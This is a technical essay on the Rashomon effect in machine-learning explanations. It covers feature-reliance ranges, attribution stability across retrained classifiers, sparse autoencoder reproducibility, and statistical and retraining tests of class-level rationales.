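The Rashomon set depends on both F and ε. The two newsgroup classifiers of Arras and colleagues were almost equally accurate, but they belong to the same set only if F includes neural networks as well as linear classifiers. A larger ε adds more models to the set, and with them more ways of using the features.

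Good models can use different features, usually because the features overlap. Fisher and colleagues give the example of age and accumulated wealth, which are correlated and may both predict whether someone will get a promotion. A model can do well by relying on either. Text has even more overlap, since a favourable review tends to contain several words of praise and a classifier may need only one or two.

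### A hundred retrainings

Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a task, so researchers train several and compare them. In *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions*, Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier a hundred times to find out which words would stay in a class-level list from one round to the next. They used 38,760 English web texts in eight classes: narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. Their classifier was XLM-R, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, with a new decision layer on top.

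1. Shuffle the texts and split them again, with 67% for training and the rest for validation.
2. Load the pretrained XLM-R, give the decision layer new random parameters, and train both on the training texts.
3. Classify the validation texts and keep only the correct predictions.
4. Score every word in these texts with Integrated Gradients. The scores in each text are scaled to a common length, and a word that XLM-R splits into pieces gets the score of its highest piece.
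5. Keep the twenty highest-scoring words of each text.

A word's score for a class is the average of its scores over the texts of that class in which it made the top twenty. Its selection frequency is the share of the hundred rounds in which it was selected at all. Rönnqvist and colleagues called a word stable if this share was above 70%, and ranked the stable words by average score.

The classifiers were about equally accurate overall, with a mean F1 score of 68% and a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, but their word lists differed greatly. For informational description, the class with the steadiest accuracy, the ten highest-scoring words before filtering included "lollies", "verdant", "forebears" and "gerald". Nine of the ten came from a single round, and the tenth, "colin", came from three. The first stable word, "abstract", ranked 45th but appeared in 98% of the rounds. To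 collect a hundred stable words for a class, Rönnqvist and colleagues had to go to rank 22,940 on average.

The filtered lists look much better. The top words for how-to texts, for example, include "recipe", "ingredients" and "tutorial". But no word passed the filter for the spoken class, which had only 470 texts in the whole corpus. Its F1 score averaged 26% with a standard deviation of 23 points, so the hundred classifiers were not equally accurate at recognising it.

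Even the stable words describe a class only loosely. An average text contained about ten of the hundred keywords for its class, while a text from outside the class contained between five and six, as calculated from the published measures. This is roughly what one would expect if the texts in a class are related by family resemblance.

### What made the lists unstable

Each round of the experiment changed both the training texts and the validation texts being explained, so the results do not establish that the classifiers relied on different words. A word that occurs in only one text can be selected only when that text is in the validation set, which happens in about 33 of 100 rounds. A word that occurs in two texts can be selected in about 55. Words this rare can hardly ever reach a threshold of 70, even if every classifier treats them identically.

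Rare words are also more likely to reach the top of the unfiltered list, because an average over a few texts is more likely to be extreme than an average over a thousand. Some of the instability is therefore sampling noise.

Rarity does not explain everything, though. A word found in just one text should still be eligible for selection in about 33 rounds, but "lollies" was selected in only one. "Especially", another of the ten words, must occur in a great many texts, yet it too entered a text's top twenty in only one round. Something about that round's classifier, or its Integrated Gradients scores, must have been unusual.

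Rönnqvist and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the same splits. The hundred highest-ranked stable words had a mean selection frequency of 92% for the linear classifiers and 74% for XLM-R. A linear classifier of this type has a single best solution for any training set, so only the split could change its word lists. The 92% figure therefore suggests that changing the training texts has a fairly modest effect. But the comparison favours the linear classifiers, because they ignored any word found in fewer than 0.05% of the texts, or about 13 training texts. The selection rules also differed: the thousand highest-weighted words per class for the linear classifiers, and twenty words per text for XLM-R.

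In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one source of randomness: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout (which randomly switches off parts of a network during training). They then compared heatmaps or feature scores for inputs that two networks assigned to the same class. On tabular data, networks with different initial weights generally agreed least about the most important features. On images, the level of agreement varied less between the three sources of randomness.

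They also found that the number of good models is a poor predictor of how much those models disagree. Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks close to the best accuracy, but these networks disagreed more in their predictions. In the XLM-R experiment, every round began with the same pretrained weights and only the decision layer started from new weights, so a hundred language models with separate pretraining might have agreed even less.

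The explanation method can create disagreement too. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept a trained model fixed and repeatedly recalculated its SHAP scores. SHAP fills in hidden features from a background sample, here 100 examples, and a new sample can change how the features rank. For one loan that a model refused, the three most important features in one run were entirely different from those in the next. On datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than repeating SHAP did, but on datasets with about 45,000 examples, repeating SHAP changed them more. Comparing repeated explanations of one classifier before comparing two classifiers would show how much disagreement the method itself can create.

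*AtomEx* (2026) shows how to judge such a comparison. It trains simplified models with three random seeds to imitate one image classifier, and each model divides the evidence in an image into groups of pixels. For school buses, 87% of the pixels that two of the models both counted as evidence were in matching groups. The figure was 35% when the second model was given a different school bus, so the agreement is much greater than chance. But this measure leaves out pixels that only one model counted as evidence, where they disagreed most.

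### How much any good model relies on a feature

For simpler models, one can calculate the range of possible answers instead of retraining and hoping to find it. Fisher and colleagues first define the reliance of one model f on a feature:

MR(f) = (loss when the feature's value comes from another random example) / (loss with the correct value)

An MR(f) of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the loss, and an MR(f) of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) in the Rashomon set. If the lowest value is well above 1, every good model in the family relies on the feature, and if the highest is close to 1, none relies on it much.

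Suppose X₂ is a copy of X₁ and the class agrees with both in 90% of examples. A classifier that reads only X₁ has an error rate of 10%. Scrambling X₁ raises this to 50%, so the classifier's reliance on X₁ is 5. A classifier that reads only X₂ has a reliance on X₁ of 1. Both are as accurate as possible, so model class reliance on X₁ runs from 1 to 5.

Fisher and colleagues also propose a conditional version of reliance, which swaps values of X₁ only between examples with the same X₂. It measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the example, these swaps change nothing, so every good model has a conditional reliance of 1 on X₁. The models now agree, but their conditional reliance on X₂ is also 1, so someone could wrongly conclude that neither feature is related to the class.

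They applied the ordinary version to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They considered a flexible family of models that predict the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among the models that predicted well, reliance on age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony ranged from 1.77 to 3.61, where 1.00 means no reliance. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. So every good model in the family used age, prior offences and charge type as a group, and at least one did not rely on race and sex. Extending these results to COMPAS itself requires assuming that some good model in the family relies on these features as much as COMPAS does.

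A range also gives a single unusual model as much influence as thousands of ordinary ones. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) allows this and keeps only the feature rankings on which all good models agree. Majority voting would be less strict, but it can produce circular rankings. Suppose three models rank features as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Requiring unanimity avoids such circles but leaves many pairs of features unranked.

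### The Rashomon importance distribution

The Rashomon set can change a lot from one sample to another. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) resampled a dataset of 124 examples 500 times and listed all the good decision trees for each resample. The number of trees ranged from ten to over ten thousand. In one resample, the trees' reliance on one feature ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance, so a good model could ignore the feature. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

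Their solution combines resampling with the Rashomon set:

1. Draw a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement.
2. Find all the good models for it.
3. Calculate the importance of feature j in each of them.
4. For every value k, record the share of these models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat, and average the shares over the resampled datasets.

In symbols, the Rashomon importance distribution is

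RIDⱼ(k) = E[ |{f in R : φⱼ(f) ≤ k}| / |R| ]

where φⱼ(f) is the importance of feature j in model f, R is the Rashomon set of a resampled dataset, and E is the average over such datasets. With 738 repetitions, the estimate at any given k is within 0.05 of its limit with 95% confidence. This guarantee covers only the error from stopping after finitely many repetitions, so it can't make up for a small or unrepresentative dataset.

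Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the process that produced the outcome. The intervals from a single training set contained the true importance in 95% of comparisons with new datasets. Each alternative they tried almost always missed the true value for at least one feature.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that distinguish cells with high HIV loads from cells with low ones. The most important was LINC00486, which nobody had previously connected with HIV. Its importance was above zero with 78.4% probability, meaning that about a fifth of the good trees, averaged over resampled datasets, did not rely on it. Model class reliance would have been inconclusive, because its range included zero in 96.2% of the resampled datasets. They present the gene as a direction for further study, which seems right because the cells came from only two donors,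 and resampling cells can't show whether the association would hold in other people.

The method needs a complete list of good models, which in 2023 was possible only for decision trees and a few kinds of linear model. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) makes this easier for trees by listing them from best to worst, so one can stop early. On the "bank" dataset, the feature ranking from the single best tree had a rank correlation of −0.22 with the ranking from the best 10,000. Using the best 100 trees raised the correlation to 0.64. A single model is clearly not enough, but a moderate number of good models may often be.

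### A vote among neural networks

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, collected more than 80 neural networks of different designs and let them vote on each image. They computed a heatmap for every network, rescaled it, and averaged the results. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, the consensus for pixel k is

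c(k) = (1/m) Σᵢ (Lᵢ(k) − min Lᵢ) / (max Lᵢ − min Lᵢ)

where m is the number of networks and Lᵢ is the heatmap of network i. They also used LIME, with a different way of rescaling. A network's consensus score is the similarity between its own heatmaps and the consensus.

They tested this on photographs of 200 kinds of bird, in which people had outlined each bird. The consensus matched the outlines better than any single network's heatmaps did. More accurate networks were also closer to the consensus, with a correlation of about 0.9 on the birds and 0.8 on ImageNet.

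Averaging evidently removes a lot of noise. But every photograph in the collection shows a bird, so the outline does not distinguish one species from another. A consensus that covers the whole bird may therefore reveal little about why an image belongs to its class, just as the body of a vessel does not distinguish a mug from a beer glass. The networks had also been trained on the same images, and many had closely related designs. Li and colleagues showed that the scores hardly depended on which networks they added to a group of 16 from one family, with a mean correlation of 0.96. However, all the added networks came from the same collection.

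### Whether learned features recur

The features so far have been words, pixels or table columns, but researchers also try to discover the features that a network has formed internally. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An entry might respond to adverbs of frequency, for instance. One could describe a class by the entries its members activate, but that description would be little use if a new random seed produced a different dictionary.

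*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found that training was robust to a change of seed. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared the individual entries in larger dictionaries. They paired the entries of two dictionaries one to one to maximize similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries were shared, though many of the others still had a sensible interpretation.

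Later studies suggest that much depends on dictionary size. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a dictionary with 15 entries, while *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three sizes.

| Study | Entries in the dictionary | Shared between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* | 15 | 93.3% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 512 | 91.8% |
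| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The studies used different networks and somewhat different matching rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The decline within *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is better evidence, although the largest dictionary there also used more entries at a time.

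In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on the same activity in the language model GPT-2, changing only the initial weights. For each entry, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in another dictionary. About 52% of entries recurred in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%.

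The unstable entries were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activity, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. In this respect, the unstable entries resemble the rare words in the unfiltered lists for XLM-R.

But the unstable entries were not simply noise, because taken together they covered much the same part of the space of possible activity in every dictionary. Similarly, positions on the same map can be given by distances north and east or by distances northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation where they placed 20 features in a two-dimensional plane. The dictionaries recovered the plane, but a given entry for it reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

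Something similar may happen with the words in a class-level rationale. One classifier might pick "delicious" and another "tasty", so their lists would differ even though both reflect the same regularity, praise of the taste. Comparing larger units can help. *More Than Words* (2021) scored both sentences and single words, and the sentence scores usually agreed more closely between classifiers with different initial parameters, although the word scores agreed more closely on one dataset.

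### Agreement without a regularity

Even a hundred classifiers may agree on a word because of something they have in common, rather than because the word is characteristic of the class.

One possibility is pretraining. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of text classifiers that started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the initial parameters of the layers on top. They compared the highest-scoring quarter of the words in each text between the two classifiers, then did the same for a trained classifier and a copy with random top layers. The table shows the mean Jaccard overlap across four datasets and four language models.

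| Explanation method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random top layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

The 56% overlap for Integrated Gradients is well above the roughly 14% expected from two random quarters of a text, but nearly all of it remains when one of the two classifiers has not learned to use its top layers for the task. Only SHAP's overlap differs greatly in that case. The stable words for the web texts came from Integrated Gradients and a single pretrained model, so some of their stability may also not depend on what the top layers learned. Repeating the procedure with untrained decision layers would show how much.

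A shared seed can have the same effect. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for every sparse autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection. Earlier research had matched dictionary entries between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed.

The influence of shared data is harder to rule out. The word "zlatan" was stable for narrative texts, with a selection frequency of 98%. It presumably refers to the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović, and "psg", the initials of a club he played for, is also on the list. Since narratives in general are not about Ibrahimović, the word is probably there because the corpus contains sports news from a certain period, which makes it a dataset artefact like "henry" in the space group. Reshuffling the same 38,760 texts could not reveal this. For images, *Localising Shortcut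 Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) compares heatmaps to locate the parts of an image that serve as shortcuts. Most of its correlations were highly stable across seeds, so stability does not rule out a shortcut, which is available to every network trained on the same data.

The family of models may also impose a bias. Fisher and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on two features in a curved way, but considered only linear models. With slight curvature, the range of reliance among good linear models usually contained the correct value. With stronger curvature, the range missed it too often, and larger samples generally made this worse because the good linear models shared the same error and the range narrowed around the wrong value.

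In simulations of business data by Wang and colleagues, agreement between classifiers was a better guide to the ranking of features than to the direction of their effects. Disagreement is a useful warning, but the value of agreement depends on how different the classifiers are. Agreement between two networks that differ only in their seed is much weaker evidence than agreement between a network and a linear classifier trained on texts from different sources.

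### Regularities that only one classifier uses

A pattern can be real in the data even when most accurate classifiers don't use it. The simplest case is a duplicated feature, where a classifier that uses only one copy provides no evidence that the other is uninformative.

For example, the older classifier relied heavily on the watermark on the horse photographs, while the neural network hardly used it. Keeping only the features that both classifiers used would have removed the watermark. That would suit someone who wants to learn about horses. But the watermark was associated with horses in that collection whether or not a classifier used it, so an engineer looking for faults in the dataset would have missed an important one.

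The web texts are a more harmless case. The hundred XLM-R classifiers yielded no stable words for the spoken class, but the linear classifiers yielded several, including "applause", "interview", "we" and "you", which are plausible in transcripts of speech. For other classes too, the linear classifiers picked out more function words, such as "it" and "or". Rönnqvist and colleagues note that many of these match what linguists had already established about the classes. XLM-R favoured nouns and names, so accepting only its stable words would have discarded real regularities.

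A classifier's design also affects which features it can use. A linear classifier that counts single words cannot treat "3/10" as a unit, even if that score reliably marks an unfavourable review. In image classification, a small set of pixels that is enough for one network to predict the class is often not enough for another, but this alone does not show whether the pixels carry information about the class.

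Premise 5 is therefore stricter than it needs to be for someone with labelled data. The definition of a class regularity doesn't mention classifiers, so a pattern that only one classifier found can still qualify if it is associated with the class in new examples. Someone could check "applause" by counting how often it occurs in new spoken and written texts. The premise matters more when nobody can state the pattern clearly enough to count it, or when the claim is that the class-level rationale describes the most important features of the class rather than just some of them.

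## How to test a class-level rationale against the data

The most direct way to test whether a class-level rationale is a class regularity is to count how often the pattern appears in new examples. The classifier is used only to choose which pattern to count. If the explanation method is misleading, that pattern may be a poor choice, but counting will then probably rule it out. The other tests are for patterns that nobody can describe well enough to count, and for questions that counting can't answer, such as whether the pattern belongs to the class or only to the dataset.

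### Counting in new examples

Suppose a class-level rationale for reviews that praise a beer's look is a list of 100 words. The test has four steps.

1. Split the reviews in two before training the classifier, and use only the first part to train and explain it.
2. Write down each candidate so precisely that someone could look for it without the classifier.
3. In the second part, count the reviews of each class that contain the candidate.
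4. Compare the two rates, using a threshold that allows for the number of candidates.

Suppose one of the words occurs in 60 of 500 reviews that praise the look and 30 of 500 others. Overall it occurs in 9% of reviews, so the difference between the rates, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.12 − 0.06) / √(0.09 · 0.91 · (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.3

If the word were unrelated to the class, a difference at least this large would have a probability of about 0.0009. That would be convincing if we had tested only one word, but testing 100 words gives 100 opportunities for a coincidence. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of candidates, which gives 0.0005, so the word's result is not significant after correction.

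A word that fails may still be related to the class. Even if the true rates were exactly 12% and 6%, a sample of this size would pass the threshold only a little over 40% of the time. With 1,000 reviews in each group, it would pass almost 90% of the time. Shortening the list using the first part of the data also helps. With ten candidates, the threshold would be 0.005 and the word would pass easily.

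The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of findings that are false, instead of the chance of even one false finding. It compares the smallest probability with 0.0005, the second smallest with 0.001, and so on. The word would pass if at least one other candidate had a smaller probability.

Passing the test supports the second claim on the ladder, that the word is associated with the class in held-out data from the same source. The size of the association also matters. Here the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points, so the word could be a weak sign of the class or a fairly good one.

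The count has to cover the complete reviews, since a selector can keep a word more often in one class than in the other. It should also count each review only once per word, so that a single document full of one word, like the "she" in the medical list, doesn't inflate the total. If some authors wrote many of the texts, it is safer to keep each author's texts in the same part, because otherwise "henry" could pass just because the same Henry posted in both parts.

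### Patterns that matter only alongside others

Counting features one at a time would discard age in the blood pressure example, and perhaps also the "3" in "3/10". The simplest remedy is to count the combination. If nobody knows which combination matters, one can test whether a feature T adds anything to the other features Z. The hypothesis to reject is

P(Y | T, Z) = P(Y | Z)

The conditional randomisation test does this by replacing T with values that fit the other features but have no further connection to the class:

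1. Measure how accurately a classifier predicts the class from T and Z.
2. For each example, draw a new value of T from its distribution given Z, ignoring the label, and measure the accuracy again.
3. Repeat the second step many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of repetitions at least as accurate as the original) / (1 + the number of repetitions).

In the suppressor example, X₁ is the class signal plus noise and X₂ is the noise alone. A redrawn X₂ is consistent with X₁ but no longer matches the actual noise, so accuracy falls from 100% to 69%, the accuracy of X₁ alone. X₂ therefore passes the test. Meeting a threshold of 0.0005 requires at least 1,999 repetitions.

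Knockoffs test all the features together. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature, built without using the label, that has the same relationships with the other features as the original. The analyst trains a model on the originals and the knockoffs, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from its original's. If a feature adds nothing, the difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative differences indicates how many large positive ones to expect by chance. If 40 features have a difference of at least t and three have a difference of −t or less, the estimated share of false findings among the 40 is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%.

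| Associated with the class alone? | Adds to the other features? | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The feature is a regularity, and the others do not fully replace it |
| Yes | No | The feature is a regularity, but the others carry the same information, as with an exact copy |
| No | Yes | The feature matters only in combination, so a description of the class should state the combination |
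| No | No | There is no evidence for the feature in this sample |

Both methods require a good model of how the features depend on one another. Such a model is realistic to build for a table with a few dozen columns but difficult for text and images. If the model is poor, the artificial values will differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the class, and the test may report features that add no information about the class.

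### Starting from the texts

One can also look for differences between classes without explaining a classifier first. HypotheSAEs, which Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, proposes differences in plain language. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, describe its three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder turns each text into a short list of active features from a learned dictionary.
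2. A Lasso model selects the features that best predict the class.
3. A language model reads texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and texts in which it is inactive, and describes the difference in a sentence.

The second step uses a simple classifier, so the features it selects could still be coincidences or depend on the dictionary. The third step produces a description that anyone can check. A person or language model without access to the labels can mark which held-out texts fit the description, and one can then compare the rates as before. The check should use the description rather than the feature that inspired it, because the two may not match. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) recommends that anyone who generates many hypotheses use tests designed for many hypotheses.

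A difference can pass the test and still be uninteresting. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists differences between the responses of several language models. One hypothesis is that responses contain corrupted characters, which may have more to do with how the text was stored than with the language model.

Xu and colleagues address differences that another variable explains. Their example is that mentions of national parks predict a US politician's party, because states differ in how much public land they have. Suppose there are 100 speeches from each of two states:

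| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Western state, speeches that mention parks | 32 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Eastern state, speeches that mention parks | 1 of 20 | 4 of 80 |
| Both states | 33 of 100 | 12 of 100 |

Within each state, the parties mention parks equally often (40% in the west and 5% in the east). The overall difference would pass a held-out test, but it comes entirely from where the politicians live. Xu and colleagues remove such differences by subtracting each group's average from both the features and the labels before the Lasso step. They also give small groups more weight.

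One test compared the ordinary Lasso with an adjusted version on two collections of US congressional bill summaries with known differences. When the relevant topics were rare, the ordinary Lasso scored 0.39 on average and the adjusted version scored 0.73, where 1 means the method recovered the same hypothesis and 0.5 means it recovered a related one. But the adjusted version assumes that a difference has the same direction in every group. When the differences reversed in bills from after 2011, only another version, which lets a feature's effect vary between groups, recovered them.

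If a word or theme appears in both a class-level rationale and a list produced this way, it is unlikely to be an artefact of the explanation method. It could still be a dataset artefact, since both methods use the same texts.

### Training new classifiers on the rationales

Counting does not work for a pattern made of a few scattered pixels in a different place in every image. One can instead mask everything except the rationales, train a new classifier on what remains, and test it on new examples masked in the same way.

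Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, did this for CIFAR-10. They applied the backward selection method from their earlier work to networks trained on complete images. The method repeatedly masks the pixel that matters least to the network's confidence in its own prediction. They kept the last 5% of pixels left unmasked, about 51 of the 1,024 in each image, and set the rest to zero. They then trained new networks on these pixels with the true labels. The table shows the accuracy of three network designs on test images.

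| Pixels available in training and testing | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| 5%, selected by a ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| 5%, selected by a ResNet18 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| 5%, selected by a VGG16 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |
| 5%, selected at random | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

For the new networks, the selected pixels were nearly as good as complete images and far better than random pixels, but people could do little with them. Four participants were tested on 100 images that the networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They were right 19.2% of the time with 5% of the pixels and 68.2% with half of them, compared with 10% for guessing. The comparison with the networks is somewhat unfair, because the new networks had trained on thousands of such images and the participants had no practice.

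Networks trained on complete images also did badly when classifying from pixels that another network had selected. One ResNet18 correctly classified 94.8% of the test images from the 5% of pixels it had selected itself. Given the same pixels, another ResNet18 trained the same way from a different random start classified only 25.8% of the images correctly, a ResNet20 classified 29.2%, and a VGG16 classified 27.5%.

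Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the benchmark, which networks learn although people see nothing meaningful in them. They explain the poor transfer by saying that there are many such patterns and each network relies on different ones. They also conclude that the patterns are not specific to the network that selected them, because new networks of any design could learn from the selected pixels.

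### Whether the mask carries the prediction

The objection is that the selected pixels may reveal what the first network predicted, just as a comma can reveal what a selector inferred from a review. There are so many ways to choose 51 of 1,024 pixels that one choice can carry almost 290 bits of information, and naming one of ten classes takes only 3.3 bits. Backward selection may convey the class without being designed to, because it chooses each image's pixels to support one particular class. If it tends to keep different positions or colours for "frog" than for "ship", a new network can learn that difference.

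The table supports this objection considerably. A ResNet20 is right 92.5% of the time with complete images but 94.9% with the pixels that a ResNet18 selected. It is hard to see how deleting 95% of an image could help, unless the selection reflects processing that the ResNet20 could not do as well itself. A new ResNet18 does worse, at 92.5%, when a ResNet20 selects the pixels. In all three rows, the accuracy is close to that of the network that selected the pixels and hardly depends on the network that learned from them.

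The study's controls don't rule out the objection. Random pixels control for the number of pixels, but a random mask can't reveal the class because it is unrelated to it. Selecting pixels for the predicted class instead of the true one keeps the true label out of the mask, but the mask still depends on the prediction, which is correct about 95% of the time.

Carter and colleagues also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of 2,000 similar images. Networks that used pixels selected by a ResNet18 were right 89.5% of the time, compared with 88.9% for ResNet18s that used complete images. But the ResNet18 that made the selections also selected the pixels in the new images, so its predictions would have carried over to the networks that used them.

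They do not report the most useful control, which is to train a network on the masks alone, with every remaining pixel set to the same colour. If it could still tell the classes apart, the positions of the pixels would reveal the class. If it couldn't, the choice of colours might still reveal it, for example if the selection favoured blue pixels whenever the original network predicted "airplane". A second control would apply the mask chosen for a photograph of a dog to one of a cat. If the new network then predicted "dog", it would be responding to the mask.

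The result for random pixels is therefore the strongest evidence for real patterns. Their positions carry no information about the class, yet the networks were right about half the time, so even a scattered 5% of pixels contains a good deal of information about the class. The extra accuracy from selected pixels is much harder to interpret. It shows that the selected pixels preserve the first network's prediction, but not that they would be informative if that network hadn't chosen them.

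On ImageNet, with 10% of the pixels, selection made less difference. New Inception v3 networks were right 71.4% of the time with selected pixels and 64.5% with random ones. The right class was among their top five guesses slightly more often with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

The selected positions would also make a poor average heatmap. For the ResNet20, they were concentrated along the bottom edge of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that this came from how the procedure chose between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke such ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre.

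### Removing features and hiding them at random

The best-known retraining test is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). ROAR removes the highest-scoring features from every training and test input, trains a new classifier and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, the fall could be because the features were informative or because the classifier had never encountered inputs with features removed.

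A large fall in accuracy after removing features suggests that they contained information the rest of the input does not provide. If accuracy stays the same, the features may have been uninformative, or the rest of the input may contain the same information. If a feature has exact copies, for example, accuracy might not fall until every copy is removed.

Mask leakage makes a rationale seem less important than it is in this test, but more informative in the test of Carter and colleagues, which keeps the rationale and hides the rest. When the pixels of a bird are removed, the blank area still has the shape of a bird, so accuracy stays high. To reduce this leakage, a variant called ROAD fills the gaps with noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, which makes the outline of the mask hard to recognise.

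The shape of a mask can affect accuracy even when it carries no information about the class. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random parts of photographs of 200 bird species. Newly trained networks were right 71% of the time when half of the pixels were removed individually, but only 28% of the time when a single rectangle of the same total area was removed. A rectangle can cover the bird, which stays mostly recognisable when the missing pixels are scattered.

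Blurring a heatmap makes the removed area more compact, so it should improve the ROAR score without adding any information about the classifier. Song and colleagues found that blurring improved the score in 150 of 162 comparisons with ROAR and 154 of 162 with ROAD. A class-level rationale that does well in a removal test may therefore do so because of its shape. A suitable control would assign the same masks to images at random, which preserves the masks' shapes but breaks their connection with the images' content.

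Another solution is to train a single evaluator on randomly masked inputs, so that it can't learn a code. Jethani and colleagues used this method to measure label leakage. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a version called Eval-X, in which training hides each pixel with a probability of 50%. With 1,024 pixels, however, this training would almost never produce an image with only 51 visible, so the evaluator's predictions for such images would be unreliable. Training should therefore vary the share of hidden pixels. *Don't be fooled* requires only that every possible subset can occur, and notes that using a single evaluator also takes much less computation than retraining for every explanation method.

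If such an evaluator recognises the class from held-out rationales, and does clearly better than when the same masks are applied to the wrong images, the content of the rationales is probably informative. If only a retrained classifier recognises the class, a code is the more likely explanation. If neither does, the rationale is not enough by itself, although it may still matter together with the rest of the input.

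For many class-level rationales, using the same mask for every input is a simpler way to avoid leakage. One could combine the word lists of all classes, delete all words not on the combined list from every text, and train a new classifier on the result. The choice of which words to keep then doesn't depend on the text's class, so it can't leak the class. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) does something similar with recordings of brain activity. It averages the relevance maps of a group and uses a single mask based on that average to select the features for retraining.

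### Planting a known pattern

The tests so far examine a particular rationale. One can also test the procedure that produced it by adding a pattern to the data and checking whether the procedure finds the pattern, and whether it reports the pattern even when the classifier doesn't use it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. For the hand X-rays, the networks had to place the patient in one of five age categories. The researchers added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check without any explanation method whether a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often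 the prediction switched to the class with the signal. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as normal if less than 10% did.

Researchers compared heatmaps of images with the tag to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. They used a similarity scale on which identical images score 1 and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, normal network |
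|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps of normal networks highlighted the tag almost as much as those of networks that relied on it, and for dogs the plain gradient highlighted it slightly more in the normal networks. The methods seem to work fairly well only if one ignores the normal networks. This agrees with what *Feature salience* later found for watermarks. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it.

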